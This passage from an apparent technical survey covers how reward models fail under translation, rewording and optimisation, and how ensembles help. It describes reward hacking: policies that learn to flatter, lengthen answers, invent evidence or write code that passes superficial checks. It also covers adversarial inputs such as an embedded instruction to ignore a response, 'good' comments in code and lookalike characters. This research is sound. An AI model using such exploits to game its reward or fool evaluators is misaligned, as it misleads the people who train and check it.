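Both tests assume that the better summary remains better after the change. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that this is unclear for heavily damaged text, but it is also doubtful for lighter damage. The summaries average somewhat under 30 words, so 15% damage affects about four words. If a summary's accuracy depended on one of those words, the label may now be wrong, in which case the test counts a sensible choice as an error.

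Translation is easier to check. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages and asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better response in a sample of pairs. Their choices matched the original labels in 80.0% to 86.7% of cases at first, and in 94.2% to 98.0% after the researchers filtered and corrected the data. Most of the early disagreements were mistakes by annotators, who preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers discussed these cases with them, so the later figures are not fully independent. Still, labels based on a clear fault in one response seem to remain valid after careful translation.

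The summaries are a less favourable case, because their labels often depend on finer differences and LeVine and colleagues report no check by native speakers. Scorers were also 1 to 3 points more accurate with the better of two translation programs that Gureja and colleagues compared. Poor translation could therefore explain part of DeBERTa's 6.6-point drop, though probably not all of it.

LeVine and colleagues suggest that the loss was fairly small because the scorer's base model, DeBERTa-v3, had learned connections between languages from multilingual pretraining data. There is little support for this. Pengcheng He and colleagues trained the large model on the same 160 gigabytes of text as RoBERTa, drawn from English sources, and trained a separate model, mDeBERTa, on multilingual data. English web data does contain some foreign text. A simpler explanation is that French, German and Spanish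 share an alphabet and many word fragments with English, and that a long summary usually stays long in translation, which would help preserve its score if the scorer favours length. Repeating the test in Hindi or Chinese would help to separate these explanations.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with an energy score

If a scorer cannot be trusted on unfamiliar text, it would help to know when it has received some. LeVine and colleagues tried to find out from the scores alone, using a formula known as the energy score:

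E = −log(exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

The idea comes from ordinary classifiers, whose outputs tend to be larger when an input resembles the training examples of some class. High energy is therefore a sign of an unfamiliar input. If the apple answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the energy is −1.57. If both scores were 5 lower, the energy would be 3.43.

The energy score distinguished translated inputs from English ones with an AUC (50% is chance) of 63.1% when only the source text was translated, 72.8% when only the summaries were, and 77.1% when both were.

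These figures are too low for the detector to serve as a safeguard. Even when both the prompt and the response are translated, a threshold that passes 95% of English inputs as familiar also passes 60.2% of the translated ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons are in French and the rest are in English. The detector would flag about 45 English comparisons and 40 French ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false, and it would miss 60 French comparisons. A simple language-identification program would detect this obvious shift far better.

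The formula also has a weaker basis in reward models than in ordinary classifiers, because the energy depends on the overall level of a prompt's scores, which Bradley–Terry training does not fix. In addition, two bad answers to a familiar question can both score low, which gives them high energy as well.

### Rewriting the same content

Later tests used much stronger scorers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. They tested seven classifiers, five of them built on LLaMA models. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after six of the changes for three of the classifiers: Skywork's retrained 2024 scorer; URM, which also estimates its own uncertainty; and a small version of GRM.

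| Change | Skywork, 8 billion | URM, 8 billion | GRM, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 88 → 86 | 91 → 90 |
| One letter missing from 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 85 → 85 | 90 → 86 |
| Prompt and responses paraphrased | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 90 → 76 |
| Chosen response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 92 → 64 |
| "Bad" added to each line of the correct program, "good" to each line of the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 96 → 10 |
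| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 93 → 80 |

Typing errors did little harm to the reward models' performance, but fluent paraphrases lowered it by 12 to 16 points. Some of that drop may come from the paraphrases themselves, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that wrote them could have improved a clumsy response or blurred the detail that made another one wrong. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand.

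Another change avoids this problem by replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". A reader would see no difference, so the labels must still hold, but the tokeniser produces quite different tokens. Skywork's accuracy fell from 90% to 59% and URM's from 84% to 60%. Such text is rare, though it can come from scanned documents or from someone trying to fool the reward model.

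The programming result is the most extreme. Comments have no effect on what a program does, yet adding the comment "good" or "bad" after each line outweighed the code in most pairs. This change is deliberately adversarial, and ordinary code seldom contains such comments, but it shows how easily a policy might raise its reward if it happened to start adding "good" comments to its code.

After 18 of the 28 changes, the classifier that had been the most accurate of the seven on the original pairs no longer ranked first.

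Wu and colleagues then trained a scorer to be less sensitive to wording. They started from a Llama 3 model and the human ratings in HelpSteer2, had a language model paraphrase every response, and used the loss

L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating, y′ is the paraphrase of y, and α was 10. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On the Chat Hard pairs, the loss of accuracy after rewriting fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of this improvement arose because the new scorer did worse on the original pairs, at 66.4% against 70.6%. On the rewritten pairs it did better, at 57.7% against 54.1%. When both scorers were used for best-of-64 selection or to choose training responses, a language model preferred the results from the new one in up to 59% of cases.

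### Mathematics and long conversations

The answer-format test exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In its mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "Answer". A scorer could therefore get every pair right from the format alone. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the working unchanged. In the apples example, the wrong 4 would move into the box and the correct 3 would move under the heading.

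Skywork's scorer was still right in 73% of pairs after the swap, down from 95%, so it relied on more than the box, but the original score overstated its ability. URM's accuracy fell by only 7 points, so LLaMA-based scorers depend on the format to different extents.

Skywork's second generation came out after this test. According to Liu and colleagues, its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA scorer outperformed o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, on one benchmark's mathematics comparisons, and a 3-billion-parameter version equalled it. These are strong results for models that return a score without writing out any working, but they do not show how the newer scorers would respond to a change of format.

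There is less evidence about long conversations, which are slow to label because somebody has to read all the earlier turns before judging the final reply. The truncation test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed that earlier turns affect the score, but it did not show that a scorer ranks two replies correctly when it has the whole conversation.

### Other languages

On the translated RewardBench pairs, Gureja and colleagues found that scoring classifiers scored more than 8% lower on average than in English, while generative judges scored 3% lower. URM averaged 76.2% over the 23 languages, ranging from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Its accuracy fell by 20.8 points in ordinary chat but only 3.4 in safety, so an average across tasks can obscure a serious loss in one of them.

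*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that classifiers were competitive in English but generally fell behind the leading generative judges across languages. Both kinds of model did worse in languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. Newer classifiers have improved. *CroCo* (2026) reports that Skywork's second-generation Qwen3 classifier outperformed the models in the original multilingual test.

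Accuracy can fall much further in languages with little text online. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) translated three preference datasets into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, all spoken in India, and checked the translations by hand. Skywork's 2024 LLaMA-based reward model averaged about 52% accuracy over the twelve combinations of language and dataset. In one Bodo example, where the user asks how to hotwire a car, it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64), although it ranked the two correctly in English.

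Language only partly explains the low average, because two of the datasets, WebGPT and Anthropic's conversations, were already difficult for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa classifier in English. Ghosal and colleagues improved the results by adding examples from related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, to the prompt, without retraining the scorer. Accuracy on the safety dataset in Santali rose from 43.8% to 67.9%.

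### Scores that shift with the language

A reward model can rank responses correctly in two languages and still score each language on a different scale. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used four reward models, two of them built on LLaMA, to score the same content in English and 22 other languages. Scores tended to be higher for languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81), and English had the lowest average.

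The difference matters whenever developers apply one threshold to all languages. With a threshold at the median score, Skywork's 2024 LLaMA scorer accepted 23% of the English responses in the safety section and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Its accuracy on pairs, 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, does not reveal this gap. For example, the worse response to a question about why free speech leads to hate speech accepts that premise. It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

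Zhou and colleagues suspect that the scorers give higher scores when they are less certain. Average scores rose with the total surprise of each text, which is the negative log-probability that the base model gives to all its tokens together. But surprise per token was almost the same in every language, so the total mostly reflects the number of tokens, and the tokeniser splits text in less familiar languages into more tokens. The scorers might therefore be rewarding longer sequences. Other measures of uncertainty that do not use token probabilities also rose with the scores, which supports the researchers' explanation, although uncertainty did not account for all of the difference between languages.

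The content may also have differed slightly. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues report that they used Google Translate and then had people check and filter the results.

Subtracting a separate offset for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. Part of the remaining gap exists because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, which an offset cannot correct. Developers also have to identify the language first. When the researchers put an English frame around Hindi content, a common language-identification program labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the lower English threshold to these mixed texts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

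### Scores that shift with the prompt

Scoring scales also differ between prompts in the same language. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 responses to each of ten prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. For most prompts, the scores did not rise evenly with rank, and the mismatch varied from prompt to prompt. The scorer was built on Google's PaLM 2, so the exact pattern may not carry over to LLaMA.

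This mismatch is a different kind of miscalibration from the one ECE measures. It matters during reinforcement learning because developers normally use one KL coefficient for all prompts. If the scores for one prompt range over 10 points and those for another over 1 point, the policy will change much more on the first prompt under the same KL penalty, even if its responses differ no more in quality.

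Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats, counting a tie as half. For a prompt x and K sampled responses,

C(x, y) = (number of responses that score below y + ½ × number of ties) / K

A response that outscores 90 of 100 sampled responses gets 0.9 on every prompt, whatever the original scale. With K = 100 samples, there is a 95% probability that the estimates for all responses to a prompt are within 0.14 of the true share of responses they outscore. According to a larger PaLM 2 scorer, policies trained on these shares did better than those trained with existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as well on summaries.

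The conversion keeps the order of the responses but discards how far apart their scores are. If all 100 responses to a prompt are about equally good, their shares still run from 0 to 1, so the policy receives large differences in reward for what may be noise in the scores.

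## What happens when a model is trained against the score

Best-of-n selection keeps the responses that the reward model scores highest, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, so both favor responses that the reward model overrates. An error that rarely matters on a fixed benchmark, where researchers choose the responses, can therefore come to dominate a policy's output.

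### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose each reward is the true quality of a response plus an error. The table gives invented values for six answers to the apples question.

| Answer | True quality | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Correct, with full working | 2.8 | +0.1 | 2.9 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 2.0 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Long, friendly and wrong | 1.0 | +2.3 | 3.3 |
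| Short and wrong | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| A bare "5" | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The errors add up to zero, and the scorer puts 11 of the 15 possible pairs in the right order. Best-of-6 selection still returns the long wrong answer, which ranks fourth in quality. Higher quality and positive error both raise the reward, so the response with the highest reward tends to have a large positive error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

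expected quality = average quality + (reward − average reward) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error vary equally, half of any advantage in reward is error. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of 16 responses has an expected reward 2.5 above average but an expected quality only 1.25 above average. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from more responses still improves quality in this case, but only half as much as it raises the reward.

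The share of a reward difference that reflects real quality can shrink during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, observed that a policy's responses to the same prompt become more alike late in reinforcement learning, and that the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. If quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.5, two thirds of a reward difference reflects quality on average. If the variance of quality falls to 0.1 while the variance of error stays the same, only one sixth does.

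### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula also depends on large errors being very rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality still follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. An error then exceeds 10 once in 1,000 responses, while quality exceeds 10 less than once in 10²³. Almost every response with a reward above 10 therefore has ordinary quality.

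Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in cases like this, raising the selection threshold eventually brings the average quality of the selected responses back to where it started. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Suppose a policy raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to 1/t. This adds about 1 or more to the average reward for any large t. The table shows the KL divergence this change would require in two cases, one where the starting policy's rewards have the heavy tail just described and one where they follow a normal distribution.

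| Reward threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

If the rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, the policy can get the same gain with less and less divergence by producing rarer and more extreme responses. This takes more and more divergence if the rewards are normally distributed, because extreme responses are so improbable before training. Raising all the rewards by 1 would then take much less divergence (0.5).

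The available measurements suggest that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model built on Llama 2, to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, and the rewards were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

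If a reward model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty should keep improving quality. Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, and they give an example where this dependence makes strong selection useless even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

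In their example, quality has a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The probability that a response has a quality above 6 is about one in a billion. A middling response with an error of at least 5 is far more likely, so nearly all responses with rewards above 6 are middling. Something similar could happen with a real scorer if its errors are largest on unusual responses that are not especially good.

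### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring how quality changes as optimisation against the score increases takes far more judgements than people can supply. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies this design on the grounds that a small model imitating a large one resembles an ordinary reward model imitating people.

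All the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so the experiment did not test DeBERTa or LLaMA. Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small reward model. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose, reached a peak and fell. This is overoptimisation. Two formulas fitted the true reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

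reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R is the gain in true reward over the starting policy. A larger α means a steeper initial gain, and a larger β means the gain erodes sooner. Both depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mostly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

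For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 196 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

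The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and falls to zero at d = α/β = 5, or about 196 billion, far more than anyone would generate for one prompt. Sixteen candidates provide 79% of the maximum gain. With these values, a developer using best-of-n would waste computation long before doing much harm. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then successfully tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

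Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. With α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and falls to zero at d ≈ 7.4. The formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning also needs much more KL divergence than the other method for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The methods look more alike when optimisation is measured by the small model's score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

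### Reward-model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models led to higher true rewards that eroded more slowly. For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

More preference pairs helped too. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues found that training for four epochs on the same pairs gave no improvement over one, while one epoch on four times as many pairs gave substantially better results.

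Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which the true reward peaked, or the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. The larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level. This comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern could break down with policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

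Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. When they added one, training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the true reward at any given divergence was no better than without it. The penalty worked like stopping training early, which can keep a policy from going past the peak in true reward but does not raise that peak. It also increased the small reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true improvement. They caution that these results may depend heavily on the training settings.

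### Later tests with larger models

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the source of the true reward and trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then optimised against the Qwen3 models, not the Llama one.

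Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of m independent values from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, which explains the square root and the logarithm.

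According to this formula, extra divergence helps only up to about log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons raises that limit by about 0.7. In best-of-n selection, where the divergence is close to log n − 1, doubling the comparisons also roughly doubles the number of candidates worth generating.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of candidates at which each reward model gave the highest true reward. For the smallest Qwen3 model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this number, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rose by only 40%, so extra data of the same kind brings rapidly diminishing returns.

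The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. A curve based on log M fitted the smallest model's results almost as well, at 99.0%, although √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger models. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

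Noisy labels did not change the pattern. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, √(log M) still explained around 95% of the variation. They tested best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of training with a KL penalty, but did not train a policy or use human preferences. Razin and colleagues did train policies, and also found that true quality could eventually fall.

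The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites similar declines at high KL divergence with DPO, which has no separate reward model. It also describes generative reward models that were more accurate on validation tasks when they reasoned before answering. But this advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers trained policies against them.

Experiments that use a large reward model in place of people do not detect errors in human judgement. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which human evaluators rated a policy 9.4 points higher after RLHF, although its true performance had fallen by 1.8 points. The policy had learned to invent evidence, argue consistently from faulty logic, and write unreadable code that passed superficial checks.

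### How much of the reward came from longer outputs

*A Long Way to Go* measured how much reward a policy can gain from a single feature, length. It trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies using PPO and reward models of the same size. It then sorted responses from before and after training by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each group. An increase within a group comes almost entirely from something other than length.

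| Training data | Average length before and after | Gain in reward | Share of the gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, general questions | 100 to 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack Exchange, technical questions | 203 to 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53.4% |
| RLCD, synthetic conversations | 59 to 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The share not due to length was 2.0%, but this estimate is rough because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers tripled the KL coefficient, the average length rose only to 120 tokens, but length still accounted for all but 15.1% of the gain. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, which may explain why less of their gain came from length.

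The WebGPT data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the scores of a reward model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.72 with length across sets of eight responses to the same prompt. When the reward model was confident but wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. Training the policy against these scores more than doubled the length of its answers.

To test how much the reward models contributed beyond length, the researchers replaced them with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting ones in 56% to 64% of comparisons judged by language models, about the same as the 58% to 63% for policies trained with the reward models.

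Any preference the judges had for length does not fully explain the result. The longest of eight responses from the starting policy won only 48% to 57% of comparisons, even though these responses were longer than the length-trained policy's on two of the three datasets. Without a KL penalty, the length-trained policies won 51% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to add length by writing more descriptive answers.

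Newer scorers that penalise padding in fixed tests may push policies in other directions. A policy that exploits one bias can also pick up another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy trained to exploit only a scorer's preference for length also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit only sycophancy also wrote longer responses.

### Flattery and goblins in OpenAI's models

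In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem together. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the incident, the new signal weakened the influence of other reward models.

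The tests before release did not stop the sycophantic model. Some testers thought it seemed slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and a trial with a small group of users gave positive results. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also used in training, so they were poorly suited to finding this error. A response that earned an undeserved thumbs-up would look good in both.

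OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this signal tended to score responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than responses to the same problem that did not. OpenAI does not say whether a scoring classifier or a generative judge produced the signal.

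The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The reward signal applied only to responses with that personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. When developers reuse a policy's responses as training data, a habit learned from a faulty reward can pass to later models that never train on that reward.

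OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. A tendency to leave out inconvenient facts could spread in the same way and be much harder to find than mentions of goblins, which are easy to count once someone notices them.

### Meaningless text with high scores

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward-guided search found meaningless text that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored above GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases. Random tokens scored low, so the text's unfamiliarity alone does not explain the high scores.

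The same scorer did very well on RewardBench 2, which contains no meaningless text of this kind. The result also qualifies Kwa and colleagues' evidence that reward models have light tails. They tested a different scorer and acknowledged that a stronger search might find more extreme rewards.

Ordinary training is much less likely to produce such text. It starts from a policy that writes fluently, and the policy learns only from responses it produces. A sequence with a probability of e⁻¹³⁴⁰, like the one found for Starling, will never appear by chance. The policy could reach it only through a series of small changes, most of which would have to raise the reward.

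A KL penalty adds a further obstacle. A policy that always produced that sequence would have a KL divergence of about 1,340. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be about 134 points, whereas the scores Skywork's first LLaMA scorer gave to the right and wrong solutions to the apples question differed by only about 23. With β at 0.001, the penalty would be only about 1.3 points. Some developers, including Yin and colleagues, use no penalty, so their main protection is that the policy is unlikely to generate such text.

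The penalty does much less to prevent fluent exploits. Suppose a policy opens one answer in 100 with a particular confident phrase, and training makes it open every answer that way. This adds about 4.6 to the KL divergence, which raises the penalty by 0.46 points when β is 0.1. If the scorer gives the phrase a bonus of more than that, the policy gains by using it every time, whether or not the answers are correct.

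## Ensembles, limits on optimisation and other remedies

Training pushes a policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Developers can make such responses rarer by combining several scorers, training the reward model differently or replacing it. They can also limit how far training goes, so that it stops before the policy reaches those responses.

### Mean, minimum and variance-penalised scores

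An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. It can correct errors that only some of the models make. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to rₖ:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

variance-penalised score = mean − λ × variance

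The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ controls how heavily disagreement is penalised. The table uses invented scores for the apple answers and sets λ to 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
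| Long and wrong, overrated by A | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Long and wrong, overrated by all three | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

One very high score makes the mean rank the wrong answer first, while the other two rules still rank the correct one first. When all three scorers overrate the long answer, every rule ranks the wrong answer first.

Taking the minimum can also fail because, under Bradley–Terry training, each scorer's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different offset. If scorer C scored every answer about the apples 10 points lower, the minimum would always be C's score and the other two scorers would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of (r(x, c) + r(x, r′))² to the loss, which keeps the two scores in each training pair centred on zero.

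Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a large reward model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five small Pythia scorers on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of scorers with 44 million parameters improved the final true reward over single scorers by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

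Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it, with no noticeable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final reward was considerably lower.

### Why scorers with the same base model share errors

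The five scorers in that experiment shared a base model and training data, so they could differ only in the starting weights of the score head and the order of the examples. To find out how much this limited the ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, which gave 25 scorers per task and size.

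The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they disagreed about a policy's new responses, particularly when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Two reward models from different runs chose different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. When one reward model picked a response, others from the same run rated it higher than those from other runs did, so they were also more likely to give its mistakes high scores.

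The preference data doesn't determine how to score many responses, such as those of a kind that no annotator compared. Fine-tuning starts from features that the base model already has, and reward models with the same features tend to score these responses in the same way.

In a test of best-of-n selection, a larger scorer compared each selected summary with an ordinary one from the policy. It scored the selected summary higher in 85.3% of cases on average when a single scorer made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble from one pretraining run did, and 90% when an ensemble from five pretraining runs did. Few developers can use the better kind of ensemble, because it requires pretraining the base model several times.

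Even those ensembles shared some errors. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of chatbot answers containing a list to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected training responses. In another, summaries doubled in length. When rewarded for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

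Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

An ensemble of J scorers whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. Four scorers therefore count as four when ρ = 0 and as one when ρ = 1. A panel of four real scorers, drawn from a collection that included DeBERTa models, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent scorers. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of scorers would be equivalent to only 1.8. The panel's true equivalent may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another learned scorer, and independent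 random errors in that scorer look like errors shared by the whole panel.

They also compared the combining rules on 120 grade-school mathematics questions, with 32 solutions to each from a very weak policy. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct solution. The mean of five scorers selected a correct solution for 10.0% of the questions, the minimum and the variance penalty for 10.8%, and the best single scorer for 7.5%. With so few correct solutions, these differences could be due to chance. The ensemble of five was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single scorer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

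Choosing models from different families does not guarantee enough variety in an ensemble. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. One of the four was a copy of the model being trained. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept getting more favourable.

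Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If three scorers all overrate friendly answers by 2 points, they return the same scores that three accurate scorers would if friendly answers really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an answer key.

### Averaging the weights

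An ensemble of five scorers takes five times the memory and computation of one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one base model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and sometimes the starting checkpoint. Averaging these models produces a single network that needs no more memory or computation to run than any one of them.

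Averaging works here because models fine-tuned from the same base have parameters close enough together that their average is also a good model. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. On unfamiliar summaries, the averaged model was about as accurate as an ensemble of the same models.

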